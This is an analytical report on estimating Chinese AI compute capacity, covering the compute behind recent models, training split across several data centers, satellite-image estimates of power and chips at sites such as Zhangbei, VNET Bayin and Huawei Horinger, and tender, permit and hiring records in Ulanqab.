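| Fast network | Mainly to users and other sites | Within each group of chips | Across the whole accelerator cluster |
| When a machine fails | Another server takes over | Another group takes over | The job may stop and restart |

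Power density and cooling can distinguish an AI hall from a storage hall, but not training from inference, since an operator may run both on identical racks. The main physical difference between the two is the site-wide network, whose cables and switches are indoors.

### What ten thousand chips can do

The official count of Chinese accelerator clusters includes only those with at least ten thousand chips. Ten thousand H100s need about 14 megawatts and complete about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, or 7 percent of the estimated total for training Grok 4. At that speed, the whole training run would take about four years, and longer on slower domestic chips.

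A cluster of this size can still support serious model training. Lockwood's *MAI-1* reports that Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1 on 8,192 GB200s at one site. Together, these chips have the peak speed of about 20,700 H100s and need about 17 megawatts. The main run made useful progress 90 percent of the time. In its own assessment, the developer, Microsoft AI (2026), ranks the resulting model, MAI-Thinking-1, among the strongest models of similar size in coding and scientific reasoning.

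### Strong models from small sites

Chinese laboratories have trained good models with far less computing than the size test requires. DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, is an early example. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper on checking AI-written research, quotes DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million chip-hours for the training, on the H800, the slower-networked version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. About 1,200 chips could supply those hours in 100 days.

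More recent models are larger but still need little by this measure. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, which implies about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations. The food-delivery company Meituan said it trained LongCat-2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic chips, and Cunningham estimates that the run took 10²⁵ operations. He estimates 2.4 × 10²⁵ for Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, but he used LongCat's token count because Moonshot had not disclosed K3's.

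| Model | Size of final training run | H100s needed for 100 days | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.788 million H800-hours | 1,200 | 1.6 MW |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations | 2,700 | 4 MW |
| LongCat-2.0 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| Kimi K3 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations | 6,900 | 10 MW |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 145,000 | 200 MW |

In July 2026, The Information reported that Kimi K3 had topped Arena's coding leaderboard, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. One leaderboard doesn't show that K3 was better overall. But if the estimate is even roughly right, a model that competes with the American leaders needed about a twentieth of the computing used in Grok 4's run, and its final run could have fit in a building that an analyst looking for 200-megawatt sites would ignore.

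This is partly because laboratories with fewer chips work harder to use them well. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. American laboratories also don't always use their largest training runs for their best models. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t*.

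Counting only the final run also leaves out the experiments that come before it. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* examined developers including MiniMax and Z.ai, and Cunningham suggests that the final run may be a fifth of the total or less. The size test still fails with those experiments included. If Moonshot needed five times the compute of K3's final run and spread the work over a year, about 9,500 H100s, drawing some 13 megawatts, would be enough.

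The size test works only for very large training runs. A 15-megawatt site is far too small to repeat Grok 4's run in a reasonable time, but it might train a model nearly as capable as today's best.

### Large sites that train nothing

Sites above 200 megawatts have many possible uses. China Mobile's campus in Hohhot is planned for about 510 megawatts, two and a half times the base case, but its tenants include banks and government offices. Evidence of dense power and heavy cooling would rule out storage but not inference.

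A single large cloud company could plausibly fill a 200-megawatt campus with accelerators for inference alone. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascend chips could realistically process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mainly run V4-Flash, DeepSeek's smaller model, or 3.1 to 4.8 trillion with V4-Pro. Serving the 140 trillion tokens that Chinese users consumed each day in March 2026 would take about 130,000 to 720,000 of these chips and roughly 190 megawatts to 1 gigawatt, depending on the model. The real mix of chips and models is different, and companies divide the work among many sites.

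Worldwide, leading laboratories also probably use less than half of AI computing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI computing at the end of 2025. The combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta was probably still below half. Recommendation systems, advertising and smaller developers use accelerators too.

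The type of chip may help a little in telling whether a site trains models or serves users. The best guess in Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* is that Chinese laboratories often run inference on domestic chips but rarely use them to pretrain large models. A hall full of Ascend chips is therefore more likely to serve users than to train a flagship model, though LongCat-2.0 is a large exception.

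### Training across several sites

A laboratory could also split a training run among several sites that are each too small to host it alone. How well this works depends on which part of the job requires communication between sites.

The easiest way to split training across sites is to give each site a complete copy of the model and a different share of the training text. After each step, the sites exchange gradients, the numbers used to adjust the parameters, and combine them so that all copies stay the same. Dividing a single layer of the model between sites works much worse because the chips must exchange results many times within each step, and the delays add up.

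Two sites jointly training a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would each need to send the other about 1.5 terabits per second, assuming, for illustration, that a 100-day run has 500,000 steps, or one every 17 seconds. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's technical report, describes storing most gradients in 16 bits for the exchange, which halved the traffic. At two bytes for each of 1.6 trillion parameters, each site must send about 3.2 terabytes of gradients per step.

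A 20-millisecond delay is only about a thousandth of a 17-second step. Limited bandwidth is a far bigger problem. Over a one-gigabit-per-second line like those available in Qingyang, a single exchange would take about seven hours, and all 500,000 would take about four centuries. Exchanging gradients less often would reduce the traffic, but the copies of the model would drift apart between exchanges, which can harm training.

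Delay matters more when software breaks each exchange into many messages that must wait for one another. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) found in simulation that fiber delay over tens to hundreds of kilometers could significantly reduce chip utilization, even when every site had its own copy of the model. The two-site calculation above is therefore a best case. Bandwidth is the first requirement, but a laboratory also has to design its software to hide the delay.

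*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a design for a cluster that spans several nearby buildings. Each copy of the model stays within one building or a smaller zone, so only data exchanged between copies crosses the longer links. This is good evidence that a cluster doesn't have to fit in a single hall, but weaker evidence that it can be split across sites hundreds of kilometers apart.

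Another approach assigns successive layers of the model to different sites, each passing intermediate results to the next. *CrossPipe* (2025) schedules the work to account for both delay and bandwidth. *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026) explains the main risk, which is that one slow link leaves the chips after it idle.

The hardware test in *GeoPipe* (2025) used Huawei's training software and 64 Ascend chips in three data centers, joined by an optical network designed to lose no data. The base case would need about 8,000 times as many Ascend chips. A test of that size can show that the equipment works together, but it provides little evidence about congestion and failures in a frontier run.

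*GeoPipe* also calls dedicated high-bandwidth networks between data centers too expensive to be practical. That is probably true for a small company but not for a frontier laboratory. At the Qingyang price of about 160,000 yuan a month per gigabit, a 1.5-terabit link would cost about 240 million yuan a month, or about $110 million over 100 days. Epoch AI puts the typical capital cost of an American AI data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, so a 200-megawatt site would cost about $9 billion. The link would add little more than 1 percent to that, and a company that leased its own fiber would probably pay less.

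### Whether linked hubs could form one frontier site

The existing network of hubs is a poor substitute for one large accelerator cluster. *Agora* lists three assumptions behind ordinary large-scale training: a fast network with a known layout, identical chips, and a stable pool of machines under one operator. The program's data centers don't fit these assumptions because they have many owners and chip families. Science and Technology Daily described many of them as "computing silos" with different standards. Cunningham found little public evidence of anyone training a single model across several chip makers' hardware.

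A few purpose-built sites are a more realistic possibility. Hohhot and Ulanqab are a little over a hundred kilometers apart, so light would take less than a millisecond to travel between them through a direct fiber. If one laboratory had 100 megawatts of H100s in each city and enough private fiber to connect them, the two halls together would meet the base case. An analyst should therefore add up the capacity of sites that share a user, a type of chip and a dedicated link, rather than use a hub's total capacity.

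More distant centers could still help with other parts of training. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model generates many answers and learns from their scores. Copies of the model in different cities can generate these answers and send back the text. The copies need updated parameters periodically, but at one byte per parameter, sending all of DeepSeek-V4-Pro over a 100-gigabit-per-second link would take about two minutes. A laboratory could pretrain its model in Ulanqab and generate answers in Guizhou or Ningxia on machines rented by the month, as any other customer could.

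## Satellite images of hub sites

The size test requires a figure for a site's power, which many Chinese operators don't publish. Analysts can estimate it from satellite images of the cooling equipment, because servers turn almost all their electricity into heat and the equipment that removes it usually stands on the roof or beside the walls. These power estimates are fairly accurate. Converting them into computing capacity is much less reliable, because capacity also depends on the chips inside, which satellite images don't show.

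### From an image to megawatts

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the institute's staff find most sites through news reports, company announcements and other people's databases. If they know only the county, they scan it in free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, which show cleared land and large roofs at ten meters per pixel. Then they buy or order sharper images of the likely sites.

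Analysts distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory by a combination of three features: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and a nearby substation. A warehouse may have the same large flat roof, but it has trucks and loading bays along its walls. Analysts used to American sites can misread Chinese ones. American substations are usually open gray lots, while Chinese substations are often inside a plain rectangular building with cables coming out of it. At Huawei's campus in Horinger, the backup generators also have their own enclosure.

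At this stage, an analyst can miss a site altogether. Amazon's standard halls, for example, have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. An analyst can also mistake a neighbor's equipment for the site's own. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by a trained imagery analyst, warns that a substation next to a data hall may supply an unrelated neighbor.

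The analyst then counts the cooling units and measures their fans, which requires images with a resolution of about 30 centimeters or better. An air-cooled chiller is a box with many small fans, while a cooling tower has a few large ones. Confusing the two types can cause a larger error than miscounting them. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's staff mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausibly high for a building of that size. They noticed the error because it was so large, and might have missed one that only doubled the power.

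To estimate how much heat each cooling unit removes, Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model uses the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area. For a Google building in Omaha with seven towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans, it gave an estimate of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in the building's permit, 144,480 gallons a minute, corresponds to about 212 megawatts under standard conversions.

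That match is unusually close. The product specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity could be up to twice the model's figure, or as little as half, depending on how the operator runs it. The next step is a division:

> IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the chillers also have to remove. If a hall has 50 chillers that remove 2.2 megawatts each, and the overhead is 1.1, its IT power is 100 megawatts. To get the draw from the grid, Epoch AI multiplies this by a peak PUE, normally 1.2 for the giant cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, which gives 120 to 140 megawatts. If the chiller model is off by the full factor of two, the IT power could be from 50 to 200 megawatts.

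Errors in practice have been smaller. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, such as a known number of chips, the model's predictions were 77 to 118 percent of that figure. Further analysis suggested that about 80 percent of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Some of this accuracy comes from the staff tuning the model with the same reference data. The model could be less accurate for Chinese cooling equipment on a cold plateau.

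Independent measurements of the same site are therefore valuable. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI used the cooling equipment to estimate 286 megawatts for the four heavily cooled buildings at Huawei's Horinger campus, and compared this with a 304-megawatt substation and 230 megawatts of backup generators. The generator figure may be low because operators of very large AI sites increasingly install less backup than their peak load. Even so, the highest figure is only about a third above the lowest.

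All three describe what the site could run. To allow for empty racks, Epoch AI multiplied its Horinger figures by about 76 percent, the reported rack occupancy in Horinger New Area, which lowers 286 megawatts to roughly 216. That rate covers the whole district, including banks' backup centers, so it is a weak guide to how full Huawei's AI halls are.

### Zhangbei and Ulanqab in Epoch AI's records

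Alibaba's site in Zhangbei and VNET's Bayin campus in Ulanqab are both in the program's hubs, and the images show two different kinds of construction.

Much of the work at Zhangbei was a cooling upgrade. Globaia (2026), which charts Epoch AI's records, dates the first new chillers on buildings 1 to 3 to July 2024. By September 2025, those buildings had all their chillers, and a large substation was visibly connected to transmission lines. Epoch AI therefore counted the buildings as operating, at 85 megawatts.

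An image from late December 2025 showed chillers on buildings 4 to 6 as well. Some of the units on buildings 4 and 5 had snow in their fan openings. Warm air from a running chiller would have melted it, so those units were probably off while others were on. Epoch AI still expected the three buildings to be ready by January 3, 2026, and doubled its estimate of the site's power to 169 megawatts from that date. The December image is its latest, so half of that estimate depends on the buildings having been ready as expected.

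The snow is weak evidence about the servers. The halls may have been waiting for equipment, or the idle chillers may have been spares. Zhangbei is also cold enough for outside air to do much of the cooling on most days, so servers could be busy on a December day while some chillers are off.

The photograph labeled "Alibaba Zhangbei Data Center" in the Federation of American Scientists study has coordinates about three kilometers from those in Epoch AI's record. Both places may well belong to Alibaba. Epoch AI generally treats buildings less than 10 kilometers apart with the same owner or operator as one data center, so the 169 megawatts may be only part of Alibaba's capacity in the county.

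VNET built its campus on empty land, where clearing began in March 2024. By February 2025 five buildings were going up, with chillers in place before any roof was complete. Epoch AI counts building 1 from July 2025 at 38 megawatts, buildings 2 and 5 from November at 133 megawatts together, and building 4 from December at 50 megawatts, for a total of 221 megawatts. These starting dates are based on the three-month allowance for fitting out each building, because the timeline cites no direct sign of operation, such as a turning fan. AI chips are scarce in China, so fitting out a finished hall might take longer than that.

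Epoch AI projects that the campus will reach 700 megawatts in the third quarter of 2027. In the same entry, it expects the nine-building section to be fully operational by "late 2027 or early 2028", so the third-quarter date could easily slip by a few months.

### The chip that the camera can't see

To get from power to chips, an analyst divides again:

> Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × overhead for servers and other IT equipment)

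For many chips, Epoch AI uses a combined overhead factor of 1.74, so a chip rated at 1,000 watts needs 1,740 watts of IT power. The number of H100-equivalents is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed at 8-bit precision, divided by the H100's peak speed at the same precision.

Epoch AI usually has to infer the type of chip. Unless a document identifies it, the staff look at which chips the owner was acquiring and assume that a chip goes into service one quarter after its sale. This gives the company's typical hardware at the time, but a particular hall may hold something else. For Zhangbei, Epoch AI assumes the H20, a slowed-down chip that Nvidia made for China under American export rules. For VNET Bayin, it assumes Huawei's Ascend 910C.

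| Site | IT power | Assumed chips | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 MW | Nvidia H20 | 32,000 | 5.3 |
| VNET Bayin | 221 MW | Ascend 910C | 123,000 | 1.8 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | Ascend 910C, some 910B | 81,000 | 2.1 |

VNET Bayin has 1.3 times the power of Zhangbei but 3.8 times the estimated computing capacity. Nearly all of the gap comes from the chips each site is assumed to use, H20s at Zhangbei and 910Cs at VNET Bayin. In Globaia's copy of the records, Zhangbei holds 213,211 H20s, each of which needs about 0.8 kilowatts and equals 0.15 of an H100. A 910C equals about 0.76 of an H100, according to Xataka, and VNET's figures imply that it needs about 1.4 kilowatts. The 910C is therefore about five times as fast as an H20 but uses less than twice the power.

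The next table keeps Zhangbei's power fixed at 169 megawatts and changes only the chip type, using Epoch AI's figures for each type's power and speed.

| If Zhangbei held | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 213,000 | 32,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 123,000 | 94,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 80,000 | 200,000 |

The same satellite images are compatible with a sixfold range of computing capacity. Errors in the power estimate matter less than uncertainty about which chips are installed. If Zhangbei's power is within a factor of 1.4 of the estimate, the site would have 23,000 to 45,000 H100-equivalents with H20s and 67,000 to 131,000 with 910Cs, so the two ranges don't overlap.

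Smuggling makes the assumption less reliable. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates the computing capacity smuggled into China through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A hall that an analyst assumes is full of H20s could contain much faster chips that its owner would rather not disclose.

Epoch AI projects that VNET Bayin will reach 388,000 H100-equivalents at 700 megawatts. That is again 1.8 kilowatts each, so the projection in effect assumes hardware like the 910C throughout. For Huawei's next building at Horinger, Epoch AI assumes the newer Ascend 950DT and gets 37,000 H100-equivalents from 135 megawatts, or about 3.6 kilowatts each. If VNET's remaining halls held that chip, the campus would reach about 250,000 H100-equivalents, but the buildings would look the same.

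Even if the estimate assumes the right chip, it gives only a peak speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same 8-bit measure but cautions against relying on peak operations alone.

### What images can distinguish

Satellite images are useful for judging how densely a company expects to pack its machines. Huawei began clearing three zones at Horinger on the same day in October 2023. The western and southern zones later got enough cooling for AI work, but the northern zone did not. An analyst who knew only the campus's owner and size might have counted all three as AI halls.

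Images taken before the roof goes on can also show a hall's foundations. The Federation of American Scientists study suggests that these may show where the rows of racks will stand, which gives a second way to estimate the hall's capacity. The foundations are visible for a few months at most, so an analyst who discovers a site late will need archived images.

Sharp images can also help distinguish a finished shell from a working hall. In March 2026, building 4 at Horinger had its cooling towers, but a crane stood over the building and no water vapor was visible above the towers, although vapor was visible at building 1. Epoch AI judged that building 4 was not yet at full capacity. By May, cars were parked in front and some of the fans had colored streaks. These streaks appear when a fan is turning, because many satellites record each color a fraction of a second apart. They show that the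 cooling was on, but not that the hall was full, since a half-empty hall also needs cooling.

Thermal images may eventually help with this. SatVu, which sells them at a resolution of 3.5 meters, told DataCentreNews UK that they give an objective view of activity at a site as it happens, but the Federation of American Scientists study leaves thermal imaging to future research. With enough images, an analyst might see whether a hall's heat rises and falls over its users' day, as it could at an inference site. But operators can fill quiet hours with other jobs, so a flat pattern would not prove that a hall was training a model.

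The pace of construction may be the most useful thing satellite images show someone watching for a crash program. New data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build in China and 18 to 24 in the United States, according to Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026). VNET's first buildings each took about a year from clearing to operation, which would look rushed in the United States but is close to normal in Inner Mongolia.

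VNET's western buildings went up more slowly. Workers cleared the land in late 2024, but none of the four buildings was complete by mid-2026, so they are on course to take about two years. Huawei's buildings at Horinger have also taken about two years from the start of the shell to nearly full operation. Slow or uneven work suggests that the owner is waiting for customers, chips or money. It is some evidence against a crash program at these two campuses, since planners in a hurry would have reason to finish the halls they had started.

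If nine halls were built at once and running within eight months, while neighboring sites kept to their usual schedules, that would be a real change of pace, and an analyst should look for the reason. The comparison with neighbors is essential in a place like Ulanqab, where Világgazdaság, citing the Financial Times, reports 89 data centers in operation or planned and commitments for about 15 gigawatts. If every site there speeds up at once, strong demand is the more likely explanation.

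Dated images of land and roofs are a better measure of construction pace than capacity charts, which can show a surge that never happened. By the end of 2024, workers had already cleared the land for most of the halls behind VNET Bayin's projected jump from 221 to 700 megawatts, which looks sudden on a chart. Gaps between images also make pace harder to measure. Epoch AI's entries list seven high-resolution images for Horinger, four for VNET Bayin and only two for Zhangbei. Globaia's *The Build-out* draws a straight line between observations, so part of any smooth curve is interpolation. Free Sentinel-2 images can fill in the dates of clearing and roofing, but not of chiller installation.

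Satellite images don't show who uses a data center or what they use it for. Epoch AI's records name likely users based on other kinds of evidence. Guessing a site's use from its scale can be misleading. TechNode (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a planned site in Inner Mongolia, as part of a gigawatt-scale project. DeepSeek intends to use the chips for inference and currently has no plans to train models on them, but in satellite images the finished site could be mistaken for China's largest frontier training site.

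### Heim and Pilz's doubts

In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists study's summary of their argument, it is hard to determine the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from an image. The study acknowledges that satellites can't see the chips, but says images can still be used to verify construction independently and make broad estimates of capacity.

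The best evidence for the reply comes from Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer Khazna announced on April 21, 2025, that the steel structures of a data center there were complete. A satellite image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. As the study acknowledges, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". But the images also cast doubt on the announced opening in the third quarter of 2025, and Khazna later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase. Chinese local governments and developers announce projects just as eagerly, so comparing announcements with satellite images is useful in the hubs too.

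The study's other case, xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, offers less support. Estimates based on the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300 megawatts. That range shows that the site is very large but leaves its capacity uncertain by a factor of 2.5. The substations gave a better estimate. The local utility had stated that one would supply 150 megawatts. Another was about the same size, and the utility's plans confirmed a second 150 megawatts. This method requires a published capacity for at least one substation.

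The study's author also worked on Epoch AI's image analysis, so the study is not an independent test of the method. The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Epoch AI's comparisons with permits and chip counts have resolved much of the doubt about power capacity, though actual consumption is still hard to observe. The doubt about chips remains, as the table for Zhangbei shows. An analyst can reasonably trust an image to show that a site exists and how far construction has progressed, give the site's power as a range, and estimate its computing capacity only for an assumed chip.

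VNET Bayin could draw about 158 to 309 megawatts, given an uncertainty of a factor of 1.4 either way, so images alone can't establish that it exceeds the size test's 200-megawatt threshold.

### Why so few Chinese sites are on the list

Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States. By September 2026 it had 86, three of them Chinese by Globaia's count. The list had grown to 99 by late November. No newer count of Chinese sites has surfaced, but Zhangbei, VNET Bayin and Huawei Horinger all have entries, so there are at least three. Xataka mentions a projection for Huawei's campus in Wuhu, which may be a fourth.

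Epoch AI estimates that the sites it covers held 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. It covers a much smaller share of China's capacity. The three hub sites total about 236,000 H100-equivalents. If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were a third of the Chinese total at the end of 2025, that total was about 2 million, and the three sites would hold 12 percent of it. Their true share is probably lower, because the total has grown since then.

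Globaia attributes the small number to the limits of open sources. Much of Epoch AI's work on American sites relies on permits that local governments post online, and such records vary widely between countries. With some exceptions, Epoch AI also excludes data centers that began operating before 2024, and it excludes planned ones until construction starts. Many sites below 100 megawatts go undetected, although a strong model may need far less power than that.

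According to the Federation of American Scientists study, satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because the buildings can be too generic to recognize without a known location. Automated searches are still mostly an idea. A site that no company, official or journalist has mentioned is therefore unlikely to enter the database, even if it is large.

So we can learn very little about a site from its absence from the list. In the earlier illustration, two in every hundred new complexes are frontier training sites. If Epoch AI listed three in ten of those and almost none of the rest, a complex's absence from the list would lower the chance that it was a frontier training site from 2 percent to 1.4 percent.

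## Tenant, chip and hiring records

To learn who uses a data center and for what, an analyst needs records from the people who buy chips, rent space, approve power and hire engineers. They make these records to do business or follow rules, so they often leave out the site's purpose.

### What each record can show

Procurement tenders are often the most detailed of these records. Buyers publish them to invite bids, so they usually give the type and number of chips and often a delivery date. In December 2025, Reuters reviewed more than 100 tenders and academic papers that named Nvidia's H200, a chip then reaching Chinese buyers through the gray market. According to LexisNexis' repost of the review, *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia's powerful H200 AI chips*, an air force medical university wanted eight H200s to train a medical language model, and a county-owned company in Jiangsu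 wanted 384. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports similar buying by universities under American restrictions.

Private laboratories can buy chips without a public tender, so tenders mostly show purchases by public bodies and state-owned companies. The Jiangsu order is less than 0.3 percent of the 145,000 H100s in the size test's base case. A tender is also only a request, and its figures may be inconsistent. One from Urumqi, in Xinjiang, describes a 20,000-petaflop center with more than 8,000 H200s, 12,000 gaming cards and 4,500 servers with Huawei's Ascend 910C. If each Huawei server held eight chips, those servers alone would supply about 27,000 petaflops at 16-bit precision.

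Leases and investor filings come from landlords and their customers. A publicly listed landlord reports how much capacity customers have ordered, but it often withholds their names and has an interest in making demand sound strong. Company registers can fill some of the gaps. In the first half of 2026, ByteDance set up four wholly owned companies in Inner Mongolia with 4.5 billion yuan of registered capital, according to Huxiu's *当乌兰察布遇见DeepSeek* (2026). One is called Ulanqab Yanbei Zhiwei Technology, a name few outsiders would connect with ByteDance. Registered capital is money an owner has pledged, so it doesn't measure construction.

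Energy reviews and other permits come from developers and the officials who approve their projects. They can give a site's location, applicant and expected load. According to Rambler's *DeepSeek построит гигантский дата-центр во Внутренней Монголии*, Bloomberg found in a database of local permits that more than a dozen companies had projects in Ulanqab. But the load in a permit is usually a maximum that the site may take years to reach, and a hall for training models can have the same load as one for running a chatbot.

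Employers have good reason to state the location and duties accurately in job advertisements. An advertisement for engineers to keep thousands of accelerators working on a single task would suggest AI training. But these engineers can work from Beijing, and the jobs at the site are mostly for people who maintain buildings, power and servers.

Reports of chip orders usually come from unnamed people at the buyer or supplier. In June 2026, SMM's *ByteDance ramps up procurement of domestic chips* (2026) reported that ByteDance was discussing an order of at least 50,000 chips from the Chinese designer Tianshu Zhixin. The talks were mainly about the designer's inference chips, which it sells separately from its training chips. Few other records give this much detail about how chips will be used. But neither company had confirmed the talks, and the report doesn't name a site, so the chips could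 go into any of ByteDance's many rented halls.

Customs and law-enforcement findings come from governments, often foreign ones. American prosecutors broke up an operation that had smuggled more than $160 million worth of H100s and H200s into China, according to PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025). At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that is about 5,300 chips. Such a case can establish what crossed a border and who sent it, but investigators often can't trace the chips past a middleman. In November 2026, a CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). The final users of those chips could be in Malaysia, Ulanqab or anywhere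 else.

### How Ulanqab became an AI center

Ulanqab shows why an analyst should check the date of any description of a hub. Huawei signed the city's first data-center agreement in 2013 and opened its site in 2016. According to Huxiu, the city's data centers mainly did storage and backup for about a decade. Alibaba Cloud opened its first project there in 2020 and ran out of capacity after demand jumped in late 2023, according to Caixin Global. Alibaba Cloud now operates nearly half of the city's data centers. The city now advertises "fertile land for tokens", having previously promoted itself as China's potato capital, according to Toyo Keizai.

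| Date | Data-center projects signed | IT power signed | AI share of computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | First agreement, with Huawei | Not reported | Not reported; storage and backup followed |
| End of 2025 | 84 | Not reported | Not reported; most projects were AI centers |
| End of June 2026 | 89 | Over 10 GW | Over 90% |
| Later in 2026 | 109 | No newer figure | Over 90% in August |

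The first three rows combine figures from Huxiu and Caixin Global. The last comes from Kiến Thức's *Trung Quốc biến thủ phủ khoai tây thành trung tâm AI*, which cites Xinhua. Officials may not count projects consistently. Huxiu lists 20 new AI projects in Ulanqab in the first half of 2026, but the number of signed projects rose by only five. Some of the 20 were probably signed earlier and reached a later stage of approval in those months.

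Electricity use gives a better idea of how much capacity is running. Caixin Global reports that internet data services in Ulanqab used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, 85.2 percent more than a year earlier. That is an average draw of about 920 megawatts. At a PUE of 1.2, about 770 megawatts would have reached the computing equipment, less than 8 percent of the 10 gigawatts that companies had signed for. Because use was growing fast, the draw at the end of June was probably above the six-month average, but most of the signed capacity wasn't running yet.

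Inner Mongolia as a whole plans to spend 731.1 billion yuan on computing infrastructure, but projects already in operation account for only 7.46 percent of that, according to Trivium China (2026).

Huxiu reported that Ulanqab had 165,000 petaflops in operation by the end of June. This is consistent with China Daily's figure of 291,000 petaflops in May for the whole Horinger data-center zone, since subtracting Hohhot's 125,000 leaves 166,000 for Ulanqab. The figures may match only because both publications drew on the same official count. If they are for 16-bit precision, which neither publication specifies, Ulanqab would have the peak speed of about 167,000 H100s.

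Much of this growth has a commercial explanation. Huxiu's article emphasizes that Ulanqab's grid belongs to the regional government and is separate from the national State Grid. The region can therefore approve direct lines from wind and solar plants even when doing so reduces its grid company's revenue. Power over such a line can cost 0.28 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with about 0.35 from the grid. For a one-gigawatt site running at 80 percent load, the difference is nearly 500 million yuan a year.

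The same article points out that eastern Inner Mongolia has a similar climate and plenty of wind but belongs to the State Grid, and that it attracted few of the region's 42 new AI projects in the first half of 2026. The comparison is imperfect because Ulanqab also had a ten-year head start and good fiber links to Beijing. Still, cheap power gives companies enough reason to crowd into one city without a state crash program.

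A large AI share does not show how much of the computing is training. Wang Chaoyang of Alibaba Cloud told Caixin Global that training was moving west for cheap energy while inference moved east toward users. He said accelerator clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips had moved inland. Alibaba has a large business in Ulanqab and should know the market, but it also wants customers for its data halls there. His description makes training more likely at a very large site in Ulanqab than at one near Shanghai. But Ulanqab is also close enough to Beijing for inference, and the city's plan covers both training and inference.

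### DeepSeek, Z.ai and Envision

In April 2026, DeepSeek advertised for a senior data-center delivery manager and a senior operations engineer in Ulanqab. The jobs paid up to 30,000 yuan a month, according to CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026). Huxiu reports that DeepSeek's recruitment page had previously listed jobs only in Hangzhou and Beijing.

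In late July, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek planned to add about a gigawatt of data-center capacity in the city. According to ServerNews, Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the company would build some of the facilities and rent others, with part of the capacity running by the end of 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek has not announced the project, whose cost and detailed schedule are unclear, according to The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia*.

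The job advertisements are good evidence that DeepSeek has machines in Ulanqab or expects to have them soon. They don't support the gigawatt figure, because a 10-megawatt hall also needs a delivery manager and an operations engineer. Huxiu infers that DeepSeek was already using rented halls, which seems likely, since an operations engineer hired in the spring of 2026 would have little to do at a site not due to open for another year and a half.

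Accounts of what DeepSeek will do in Ulanqab conflict. The city's big-data bureau lists it with Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu among companies with model-training projects there, but Bloomberg's sources said the 160,000 or more Ascend chips planned for DeepSeek's new site were for inference. Both could be right if DeepSeek trains models in rented halls and serves users from the new site. If both accounts describe the same machines, Bloomberg's is more credible because its sources gave a specific chip and number, while a city looking for investors benefits from calling a project "training".

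The chips and the money also suggest that the gigawatt will come in stages. At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, 160,000 Ascend chips would use about 220 megawatts. ServerNews reports that DeepSeek raised $7 billion in its latest funding round. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that a gigawatt site with the most advanced chips costs about $50 billion. Chinese sites usually cost much less, and a landlord can pay for part of the work, but DeepSeek will probably need more money to fill a gigawatt site.

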